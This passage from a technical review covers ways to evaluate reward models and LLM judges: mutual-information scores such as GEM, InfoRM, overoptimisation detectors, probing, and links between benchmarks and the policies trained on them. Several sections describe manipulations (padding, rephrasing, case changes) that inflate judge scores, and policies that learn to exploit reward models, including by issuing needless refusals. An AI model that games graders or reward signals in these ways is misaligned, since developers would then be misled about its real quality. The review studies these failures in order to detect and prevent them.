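| Conditional mutual information | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.89 | 0.77 |
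| Pairwise accuracy (ties count half) | 83% | 75% |
| Best-of-4 recovery | 67% | 100% |

Information, correlation and accuracy all favour the version that is worse for best-of-4.

Rounding has no effect if the scores are already coarse. When Landesberg rounded a judge's scores to 20 levels, about as many as the judge already used, neither the within-prompt correlation nor recovery changed.

### What a score does and what it could do

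The argument for mutual information is that developers can repair scores before using them. Model C needs only a change of sign, and model D only a multiplication by 100. In the word-count example, a developer could replace each length with the average quality of answers of that length, and the 400-word answer would then score highest. Model A can't be repaired this way, because its scores contain no information about which answer to a prompt is better. A developer who relied on correlation would discard C, and would keep A if the correlation were pooled.

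However, most developers use the scores without repairing them. A reward model that would be excellent only after a repair is a bad one for them, and correlation or accuracy will show this where mutual information will not. The Bradley–Terry loss is even stricter because it also depends on scale. Models B, C and D each provide 1 bit about which of two answers to a prompt is better, but the lower bound calculated from the loss is 0.70 bits for B, −1.70 for C and 0.01 for D. The difference between each bound and 1 bit is what a repair could gain.

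Some information cannot be recovered by recalibrating the scores. Suppose model E scores the answers to the first prompt 4, 3, 2 and 1, like B, but those to the second prompt 1, 2, 3 and 4, like C. Like B, it provides 2 bits whether or not the observer knows the prompt. But its within-prompt correlation and its recovery are both 0, because it picks the best answer to one prompt and the worst answer to the other. Reversing the scores only swaps which prompt gets its best answer. Whichever score the developer treats as the best, the two chosen answers have an average gold reward of 4.5, the same as a random choice.

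To use the information in E's scores, a developer would have to find out which prompts E gets backwards. The reward model that Puri and Prakash trained on harmful advice has the same problem on a larger scale, and its developer would need labelled pairs from each kind of prompt to find out where its scores can be trusted.

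## How have information measures been used to assess reward models and judges?

Checking a judge normally requires answers of known quality, but some tasks have no such labels. For example, two competent reviewers of a scientific paper may disagree about it, and there is no answer key for deciding which review is better. Mutual information can be used without these labels because it can compare one judgement with another judgement of the same thing. If two reviewers both read the paper carefully, each review should help predict the other, while a review made of generic remarks should help much less.

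### Predicting one judgement from another

In 2024, Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a score called GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information). GEM compares a candidate review with another review of the same paper. The other review does not have to be correct.

1. GPT-4o rewrites both reviews in a uniform, condensed style, so that similar writing does not count as similar content.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the candidate review and calculates the probability of the second review, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
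3. The same model calculates that probability again without seeing the candidate.
4. The score is the logarithm of the probability from step 2 minus the logarithm of the probability from step 3.

Suppose the second reviewer complains about missing baselines. If the model gives the word "baselines" a probability of 1% without the candidate and 8% with it, that word adds log₂ 8, or 3 bits, to the score. A word that becomes less likely lowers the score. The average score over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two reviewers' judgements.

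A variant called GEM-S conditions on the paper's abstract by showing it to the model in both calculations.

On about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals, GEM had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with an instructor's grades, and GEM-S had 0.48. GPT-4o had a higher correlation, 0.54, when it graded the reviews directly. GEM had the advantage when Xu and colleagues altered reviews of 300 conference papers. The table gives the resulting change in average score, in standard deviations.

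| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete sentences, then let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The ordinary judge was more sensitive than GEM to missing sentences, but it preferred reviews written from the abstract alone and gave higher scores to padded reviews.

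Xu and colleagues also used GEM to rank language models as reviewers, in a benchmark called GRE-bench. Several large models outscored the human reviewers. The humans came first only when the calculation also conditioned on a summary of the strengths and weaknesses stated by the papers' own authors. Xu and colleagues suspect that strong models repeat those points while busy human reviewers leave them out.

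GEM also needs second reviews with some human content. If every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o would probably get the highest score, because its reviews would predict the others best.

### Recognising a shared source

GEM requires the probability of each token, which many commercial models do not provide. Robertson and Koyejo's total-variation method only needs a critic to judge whether two texts are about the same source. The score is the critic's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The critic was GPT-4o-mini.

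Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on ten data sets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each source, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions under different instructions. Some instructions asked for faithful work in various styles, and others asked for distortions or minimal effort. For five of the ten data sets, the table shows how many standard deviations higher the faithful versions scored, on average, than the others. The judge in the last two columns is also GPT-4o-mini, which compared the quality of two texts at a time.

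| Task | Total-variation method | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating books | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 |
| Summarising medical papers | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
| Summarising news in a sentence | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
| Reviewing papers | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

Without the source, the judge ranked bad texts above good ones on three of the ten data sets, partly because it could not check whether a fluent text was true. But seeing the source did not always help. On one set of news articles, a judge that saw the article gave summaries with an invented conspiracy theory a win rate of 0.70, compared with 0.23 for summaries written by people.

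The total-variation method did not clearly distinguish the conspiracy theories from the human summaries either. It scored the conspiracy theories 0.62 and the human summaries 0.64. In peer review, it scored low-effort machine reviews 0.89 and real human reviews 0.82. The method measures how much recognisable content two texts share, so a wrong or low-effort text can still score highly.

The large effects in the table also come from averaging over many texts, which makes a weak measure of individual texts look strong, as it does in rankings of whole language models. For a single Reddit post, a pair of faithful summaries scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad summary 77% of the time. For peer reviews, the figure was only 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

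### Can a writer game these scores?

The main argument for information measures is the data-processing inequality, which implies that rephrasing or padding a review without consulting the paper again cannot increase its true mutual information with someone else's review. However, evaluations use an estimate of mutual information, which these changes may increase.

How far it may rise depends on the estimation error. If the average score is never more than ε away from the true information, before or after the manipulation, then

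score after ≤ information after + ε ≤ information before + ε ≤ score before + 2ε.

If the critic's error can be as large as 0.1, a manipulation could therefore raise the score by 0.2 without adding information. The error must also stay small on manipulated texts, which may be unlike the texts the critic handles well. For example, when Robertson and Koyejo changed the case of every fifth letter, the average total-variation score rose by 0.07. This change adds no information, so the formula implies an error of at least 0.035.

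The method was still more robust than a judge. Under four such attacks on the Reddit summaries, its chance of ranking two pairs correctly fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%. For the judge that saw the source, the chance fell from about 66% to as low as 54%.

A broader comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, in *Scoring Rules!* (2026), by a team that includes three of GEM's designers. They describe an information-based score as a combination of four choices:

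- the measure (ordinary or total-variation mutual information)
- the way of estimating it (calculating how much likelier two texts are to occur together than by chance, or training or prompting a critic to tell matched texts from unmatched ones)
- the unit of text (tokens, single claims or the whole text)
- the predictor (token probabilities or a language model's answers to questions)

Nine of the 12 combinations tested were new. One new combination applies total-variation mutual information to individual claims. A language model splits the second review and a review of an unrelated paper into claims, then checks which claims the candidate supports. The score is the support for claims from the second review minus the support for claims from the unrelated one, so generic remarks that fit any paper don't raise it.

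The team went on to compare three of the 12 designs with four ordinary judges on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. In 37 tests they removed or corrupted information, which should lower the score. In 30 others they changed only style, tone or length, which should not raise it. The last column gives the range of Spearman correlations with human ratings across four data sets.

| Score | Damage missed (of 37) | Manipulations that worked (of 30) | Correlation with people |
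|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Total variation, whole text | 15 | 0 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Total variation, single claims | 3 | 0 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4 | 18 | 0.30 to 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 5 | 19 | 0.26 to 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 10 | 26 | 0.21 to 0.53 |

A perfect record against manipulation is not impressive by itself, because a score that never changed would also have one. The whole-text version failed 15 of the 37 damage tests, so some of its robustness may be insensitivity. The single-claim version is more convincing, since it detected nearly all the damage and still resisted every manipulation. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference between an ordinary judge and the total-variation scores, because 20 of the 30 manipulations succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 as an ordinary judge, but none did when it served as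 the critic in those scores.

The scores rank in the opposite order on agreement with human ratings. The judges had the highest correlations on nearly every data set but were by far the easiest to manipulate. A developer who chose between these scores by correlation alone would pick one that rewards padding and confident language, and training a policy on that score would encourage both.

Neither study tested a writer who adapts to the score. Such a writer could include as many details from the source as possible, which would increase the overlap with other texts but make the answer worse to read. The data-processing inequality does not prevent this, because those details are new information about the source. A policy trained on one of these scores would probably learn to do the same. *Scoring Rules!* leaves the use of these scores as training rewards to future work.

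### Information terms in reward model training

GEM and the total-variation method score written text. A scalar reward model produces no text, so researchers have instead applied information theory to its internal representation, the list of numbers from which it calculates its score.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, used mutual information as a training objective. Their reward model compresses each answer into a short representation Z and calculates the score from Z alone. With T for the text and Y for the rater's choice, training maximises

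I(Z; Y) − β × I(T; Z | Y).

The first term measures how much information the representation Z contains about the preference. The second measures how much Z contains about the text beyond what the preference accounts for, and β sets how heavily that extra detail is penalized. If the number of commas in an answer is unrelated to which answer people prefer, storing it in Z adds to the penalty without increasing the first term.

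Neither term can be calculated exactly. Miao and colleagues replace the first with the usual Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. For the second, they make Z noisy and penalise the KL divergence between its distribution for each text and a fixed bell curve. This penalty grows as Z records a text more precisely.

The compression can remove details that are unrelated to the labels, or that barely help to predict them, but it cannot distinguish a real sign of quality from a misleading one that predicts the labels just as well. For example, if raters usually chose the longer answer, length is informative about Y, and the second term does not penalise it.

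In simulations with a gold reward model, where 25% of the training labels were deliberately wrong, the gold reward of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model rose and then fell, while that of a policy trained with InfoRM kept rising. A follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), used real preference data with GPT-4 as the grader and included a comparison for Mistral 7B.

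| | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| Share of helpfulness comparisons won by the trained policy | 8.6% | 75.5% |

The remaining 15.9% of comparisons were ties. Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy produced very different policies. Part of the gap comes from training the policy without a KL penalty, which left the ordinary reward model open to overoptimisation. Adding the penalty when training a policy with the ordinary model hardly changed the result for helpfulness (70.5% to 9.1% in InfoRM's favour), but on prompts about harmful requests InfoRM won by only 37.6% to 32.9%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the ordinary model with a KL penalty won more comparisons than InfoRM on those prompts.

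### Detecting overoptimisation from the representation

Miao and colleagues (2024) noticed that overoptimised answers, such as repetitive text or needless refusals, tended to lie far from other answers in InfoRM's representation. They used this pattern to create a warning signal called the cluster separation index.

1. Group the trained policy's answers into clusters by their representations, and find the centre of each cluster.
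2. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest answer from the starting policy.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

Suppose 90 answers form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest original answer, and the other 10 form a cluster whose centre is 20 away. The index is 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 20 = 245. If all 100 answers were in the near cluster, it would be 50. In one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. A developer could use such a jump as a cue to stop training.

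The 2025 paper replaced the index with a statistic that is easier to interpret. It is based on each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's answers, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where those answers vary little. If the starting policy's answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, only 1% of them should lie beyond a certain distance, and the statistic is the share of the trained policy's answers that do. Miao and colleagues found the same pattern of outliers with four language models on 15 data sets. They also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training, instead of using a KL penalty. For Llama 2 7B, the resulting policy won 57% of helpfulness comparisons against one trained with InfoRM and a KL penalty, and lost 13%.

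Both signals measure distance, not information, and neither requires preference labels during training. They would also react if the policy moved to a new kind of good answer. The evidence that outliers are bad answers comes from GPT-4, which labelled answers as overoptimised using a list of known symptoms, so it may have missed unfamiliar ones. The signals also depend on InfoRM's compressed representation. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers were not reliably bad answers.

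### How much of a score depends on the prompt?

A reward model can learn to score answers mostly independently of the prompt. Nearly every training pair contains two answers that appear nowhere else, so the training loss can fall even if the model's scores depend only on the answers. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a public 8-billion-parameter reward model by replacing the prompts in its training pairs with random ones. The score gaps between the two answers stayed centred on their original values.

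Mao and colleagues split the reward gap between two answers into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answers, and a prompt-related part. They require the preferences implied by the prompt-related part to have zero mutual information with the preferences the model shows when the prompt is unknown. Of the splits that meet this condition, they choose the one whose prompt-related preferences have the highest entropy.

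The solution turns out to be simple. The prompt-free part is the number d for which

average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − d))) = ½,

where the average runs over prompts that could plausibly have led to these two answers. Once d has been subtracted, the reward model favours neither answer until it knows the prompt. Suppose three prompts are equally plausible and the gaps are 3, 2 and 1. Then d is 2, and for the prompt with a gap of 3, only 1 point is prompt-related.

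A large prompt-free part can help in choosing between answers, because a garbled answer is worse than a clear one whatever the question. It becomes a problem when it reflects something like length. Mao and colleagues therefore use the split to choose training data. In each round they concentrate on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and set the others aside for later.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 72% to 82%. In a separate test with a different training set, best-of-32 selection with the new reward model won 44.7% of length-adjusted comparisons on a standard set of prompts, compared with 35.8% for the ordinary one. These results support the split as a training method, but they don't show that the prompt-related share of a reward model's gaps would predict its usefulness, because Mao and colleagues did not compare that share across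 a range of reward models. They also caution that a reward may not divide into two parts that sum to the whole, so they do not use the prompt-related part as a score.

### What the representation contains

Probing is the most direct way to find out what information a reward model holds. A researcher freezes the model and trains a simple classifier to predict some property of an answer from the model's representation of it. If the classifier succeeds on new answers, the representation contains information about that property in a form a simple classifier can use. Probing therefore measures a version of usable information in which the permitted rules are simple classifiers.

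*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark built on this idea. It covers six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each classifier is a single linear layer, like the scalar head of a reward model, trained on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers. The easy version uses two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version uses three.

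The best reward model in their tables, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no reward training, averaged 75.2% on the easy version. Most of the information the classifiers could use was therefore in the language model before reward training.

The accuracies are also less impressive than they look. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave every answer the most common label. Such a classifier provides no information about complexity, and reporting information in bits instead of accuracy would have made this obvious.

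Probing shows what information a reward model's representations contain, but not whether its score uses that information. A reward model might represent harmfulness perfectly and still give harmful answers higher scores. Even so, Huo and colleagues report that MRMBench results correlate strongly with the quality of policies trained with the reward models. They also used the representations to estimate how far to trust a score, based on the distance between a new answer and typical examples of each property. Using this estimate in training raised a policy's win rate by 5.2 percentage points.

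### Why mutual information is hard to estimate

None of the benchmarks described so far ranks reward models by mutual information and then checks the ranking by training policies. Most use agreement measures, and MRMBench uses classifier accuracy. GRE-bench uses estimated mutual information, but to rank language models on the reviews they write, not to rank reward models. InfoRM and the prompt-free split have led to better policies, but they are ways to train a reward model, not to choose between finished ones.

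The obvious way to estimate mutual information gives numbers that are too high. A researcher counts how often each combination of score and label occurs, treats the shares as probabilities and applies the definition. In a finite sample, some combinations occur more often than others by chance, and this chance variation raises the estimate. The estimate cannot be negative, so errors in different samples do not cancel out around zero.

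For a judge whose scores are unrelated to the labels, the average estimate is roughly

(score levels − 1) × (label levels − 1) / (2 × items × 0.693) bits.

With 20 score levels, 10 label levels and 500 items, a completely useless judge would seem to provide 19 × 9 / 693, or about 0.25 bits, of information. That is more than a moderately good judge really provides, since a normal relationship with a correlation of 0.47 provides only 0.18 bits. The useless judge's estimated correlation, however, would be close to zero, typically within about 0.05.

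The error also depends on how many different scores a judge uses, so it can reverse a ranking. A judge with five score levels that actually provides 0.15 bits has a bias of only 0.05 bits, so its estimate would be about 0.20 bits and it would rank below the useless judge with 20 levels.

Larger samples reduce the bias, and with 5,000 items it falls to about 0.025 bits for 20 levels. A researcher can also shuffle the labels at random many times, calculate the estimate for each shuffle and subtract the average from the original estimate, because any information that remains after shuffling must be an artefact.

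The problem is much worse within prompts, where information matters for choosing answers. Suppose each prompt has four answers, all with different scores and different gold rewards. Within each prompt, every score then corresponds to exactly one gold reward, so the counting method reports log₂ 4, or 2 bits, for every reward model, including one that scores at random. A meaningful estimate requires either many more answers per prompt or the assumption that scores relate to quality in the same way for every prompt. The lower bound from the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs relies on that assumption. Apart from sampling error, the bound can only be too low, so it does not overstate how much information a useless reward model provides.

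For long texts, there is a more basic limit on how much information a method can certify from N pairs of texts without assuming how the texts are distributed. Robertson and Koyejo extended an earlier proof of this limit. For ordinary mutual information, the limit is log₂(2kN²) bits, where 1/k is part of the permitted chance of error. With 500 pairs and k = 20, that is about 23 bits, and certifying 20 more bits would take about 1,000 times as many pairs. For total-variation mutual information, which cannot exceed 1, the limit with the same 500 pairs is 0.9999999.

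This is a reason to prefer total variation when comparing long texts, which could share far more than 23 bits, but it matters little for a reward model's scores, because a score with 20 levels can provide at most 4.3 bits. A high ceiling also doesn't make an estimate accurate. In *Scoring Rules!*, two methods of estimating the same total-variation quantity from the same claims gave estimates whose correlations with human ratings of the same student reviews were 0.47 and −0.40.

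## Do reward models that score higher on benchmarks train better language models?

Reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tend to select better answers in best-of-n sampling. The link between benchmark accuracy and policy training is weaker. A reward model that does very badly on a benchmark usually trains a bad policy, but among reward models with decent scores, the benchmark ranking is a poor predictor of which one will train the best policy.

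The evidence comes from a few outcome tests, most of which covered only seven to 17 reward models. *Whether or Where?* (October 2026) still cites two of the older tests, RewardBench 2 and PPE, for the connection between benchmarks and outcomes.

### Reward models with deliberately flipped labels

Wen and colleagues made reward models of different quality by training ten copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs, with a different share of the labels flipped for each copy. They then used each reward model as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold–proxy pairs.

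They used the proxies for best-of-n with n = 1,280 and for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, without a KL penalty. They measured the outcome as recovery, which for PPO is the gain in gold reward from training on the proxy as a share of the gain from training on the gold reward.

Accuracy on the RewardBench pairs had a validation correlation (Spearman) of 0.75 with the best-of-n results and 0.61 with the PPO results. Developers usually want to pick just one reward model, so Wen and colleagues also checked where the most accurate proxy's policy ranked among the nine. The average reciprocal of its rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on) was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a reward model picked at random. The most accurate reward model was therefore a better choice than a random one, but it often wasn't the best.

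The PPO result may be weaker because training moves the policy further from the answers in the benchmark. If so, a KL penalty should help. In a separate set of runs, the correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a moderate one, but the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between such correlations may be noise, since the same ten reward models without a penalty gave 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in these runs.

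When Wen and colleagues varied how much of the data they used to train each reward model, instead of flipping labels, accuracy predicted the best-of-n results much less well, possibly because the reward models were too similar. They also had public reward models choose among 32 answers and asked GPT-4o to grade the chosen ones. Reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy tended to choose answers with better grades, but those with similar accuracy still got noticeably different results.

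### Selection and training can favour different reward models

In the largest test, done for RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. This is high partly because the two tasks are so similar. In both, a reward model picks the best answer, from four options in the benchmark and 16 in the outcome test. Scores in the factuality domain were the best predictor, and scores in the mathematics domain were especially good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

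Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers. Stronger models got more of their 16 answers right, so the choice of reward model mattered less and results on different tasks were no longer correlated. For a developer with a strong policy, RewardBench 2 is therefore probably less predictive than the correlation of 0.87 would imply.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Three of the reward models were deliberately made bad by training them on flipped labels. Three others had a different base model from the policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two had learned from a different set of prompts. The other nine matched the policy's base model and prompts.

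The table shows the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and outcomes for different subsets, calculated from the published results for each reward model.

| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All but the worst one | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All but the three with flipped labels | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Matched, including flipped labels | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
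| Matched, without flipped labels | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The 0.72 correlation for PPO depends almost entirely on one reward model that no developer would have considered using. It scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and the policy trained with it scored 38.0. Among the nine good matched reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score.

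The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and were the best three at selecting answers. Yet the policies trained with them scored only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4, the first barely better than the starting policy. These low results account for most of the −0.72 in the table, so that figure doesn't mean that accuracy itself is harmful.

Scores on other benchmarks also correlate negatively with PPO results. Across the same 14 reward models, the correlation is −0.81 for the original RewardBench, −0.72 for both RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE, and −0.29 for the part of PPE based on human votes.

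It is unclear why a different base model should matter so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, but they did not show that this caused the poor training results. Training again with a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. They recommend using the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from one's own base model, rather than downloading the high-scoring model itself.

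The PPO scores may also hide some differences between reward models, because Malik and colleagues recorded the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. If one reward model caused the policy to collapse late in training and another did not, both could have the same score.

### Human votes on the trained policies

The experiments above measured the outcome by either another reward model's score or performance on standard tests. For PPE, Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. They used each of nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

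The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses a fixed set of preference pairs. For each of 8,000 prompts, the original policy generated 16 answers. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and one of the others, picked at random by rank, became the rejected one. The nine trained policies were then compared on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified models, and users cast 12,190 votes over six days.

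The best policy reached an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. With a gap of 44 points, people would prefer the best policy to the worst in about 56% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model's 1178, though within the margin of error.

Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted these scores, with a validation correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models barely correlated with the outcome, which supports the distinction between agreement on models and agreement on answers. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome.

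The correlation of 0.77 is probably too high. The main comparison covers more than 70 combinations of measure and prompt type, each with only nine data points. With that many unrelated measures, about two would have a correlation above 0.67 by chance. The exact number is uncertain because many of the PPE measures overlap, but the highest of many correlations tends to overstate the true one.

DPO is also an easier test for a reward model than PPO. In DPO, the reward model labels only answers from the original policy, so it never scores the unusual answers that a policy may start to produce during training. Frick and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to PPO.

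### Which prompts and answers make a benchmark predictive?

A benchmark should test the kind of prompt that the policy will answer, at least for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and outcomes separately for five types of prompt. Accuracy on mathematics correlated with best-of-n results in mathematics at 0.61, while accuracy on code, safety or chat correlated with those results at between 0.24 and 0.34. This pattern disappeared with PPO, where accuracy on safety predicted results in mathematics better (0.31) than accuracy on mathematics did (0.15). This may be because training on one type of prompt can change a policy's answers to others.

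Rewording the benchmark's prompts barely affected the correlation for best-of-n. For PPO, it fell steadily as Wen and colleagues reworded more of them.

Testing a reward model on answers from the policy it will train did not reliably help. For best-of-n, the correlation was 0.64 with answers from Llama 3 8B, the policy itself, and 0.70 with answers from Vicuna 7B, an older model. For PPO, it was 0.65 with Llama's answers and 0.53 with Vicuna's. The quality of the answers mattered more. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n contained a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO they contained a very good answer and a middling one, perhaps because the policy improves so much that the reward model has to tell good answers apart.

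The most detailed study of benchmark design is by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. Instead of comparing benchmarks directly with trained policies, they used a yardstick called the degree of overoptimisation, γ. It compares two curves, both showing how the gold reward of the selected answer changes as n grows in best-of-n. The first, f, is for selection by the gold reward itself, and the second, g, is for selection by the reward model:

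γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx,

where x is the square root of the KL divergence and both curves start from zero gain. If the reward model always achieves 70% of the gain from perfect selection, γ is 0.3.

The name is slightly misleading, because γ measures how much of the possible gain is lost, whether through overoptimisation or inaccuracy. A reward model that chose at random would have a flat curve and a γ of 1, even though the gold reward never fell.

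Kim and colleagues calculated γ for 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers to each. This required scoring more than 500,000 answers per reward model, so they looked for a small benchmark that would predict γ. They tried 16 designs, and the table shows the squared correlation (r²) between pairwise accuracy and γ for six of them, with correct answers as the gold reward.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
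|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
| One from GPT-4o in three styles | One from GPT-4o in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | 0.85 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | 0.89 |

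The RewardBench design fails because the right and wrong answers differ in obvious ways besides correctness. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, the versions rewritten by GPT-4o averaged 407, and the wrong answers were much longer than the human ones. A reward model could get these pairs right or wrong because of length and style. Most of the improvement comes from removing these differences, and adding more answers per prompt after that helps only a little.

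The value of γ itself had an r² above 0.7 with PPO results. Its correlation with best-of-n results is less informative, because γ comes from a best-of-n experiment with the same policy and, in one of the two tests, the same problems.

A stricter way to score accuracy gives credit only when every right answer beats every wrong one. This raised the r² with γ from 0.89 to 0.94 for the last design in the table, but it tended to predict PPO results less well. Kim and colleagues report an r² with PPO above 0.83 for one design and 0.74 for another that correlated more strongly with γ. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.91 and 0.86 over roughly ten reward models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

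### Rival measures

Wen and colleagues also tested whether other measures predict outcomes better than pairwise accuracy does. They collected five answers to each prompt and calculated each measure by comparing answers to the same prompt.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two answers | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.66 | 0.69 |
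| Kendall correlation | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Best-of-5 recovery | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Chatterjee's ξ came first in both columns, by 0.01 or less. It is the closest in the table to an information measure because it ignores whether a relationship is positive or negative. Its lead is smaller than the variation between samples of answers (about 0.03), so the result isn't evidence that measures of information predict outcomes better than measures of agreement. The main weakness of ξ is that it can't distinguish a reward model that ranks answers backwards from one that ranks them correctly, and this test could have exposed that only if some of the ten reward models ranked answers backwards.

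Calibration error was almost useless, which is no surprise for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters.

Using five answers per prompt instead of two improved every measure except calibration error, but the choice of answers mattered more. For best-of-n, the original RewardBench pairs had a correlation of 0.75, higher than any in the table. More answers also take more work to label. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of human comparisons, adding answers per prompt helped a little for best-of-n and made no clear difference for PPO.

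### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative judges give reasons for their verdicts, so those reasons can be evaluated too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges that were almost equally accurate. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and RRM-32B scored 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written comments, and they were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. But when each judge supervised the training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose.

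Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the judges' reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. A judge correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer contains a bulleted list. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write more lists instead of becoming more sympathetic.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons for each pair, based on the correct label or the human comments, and then checked whether the judge had named the same deciding factors. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which both the verdict and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B gave the correct verdict for 74.1% of pairs, but 40% of those verdicts had the wrong reasons, so its fidelity score was 44.5%. For RRM-32B, 59% of correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, and the fidelity score was 30.6%.

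Lai and colleagues compared accuracy and fidelity with the average score of the trained policies on eight tests. On HelpSteer3, the validation correlation was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for fidelity. These figures match the correlations across seven judges: RRM-32B, two ordinary Qwen3 models, and two further-trained versions of each. The last two columns below are calculated from the published results for the six judges other than RRM-32B.

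| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, six | Fidelity, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, accuracy predicts the outcome fairly well and fidelity's advantage shrinks a lot. RRM-32B is a real example of an accurate reward model that trains a bad policy, and fidelity did identify it, but one case cannot show how common the problem is.

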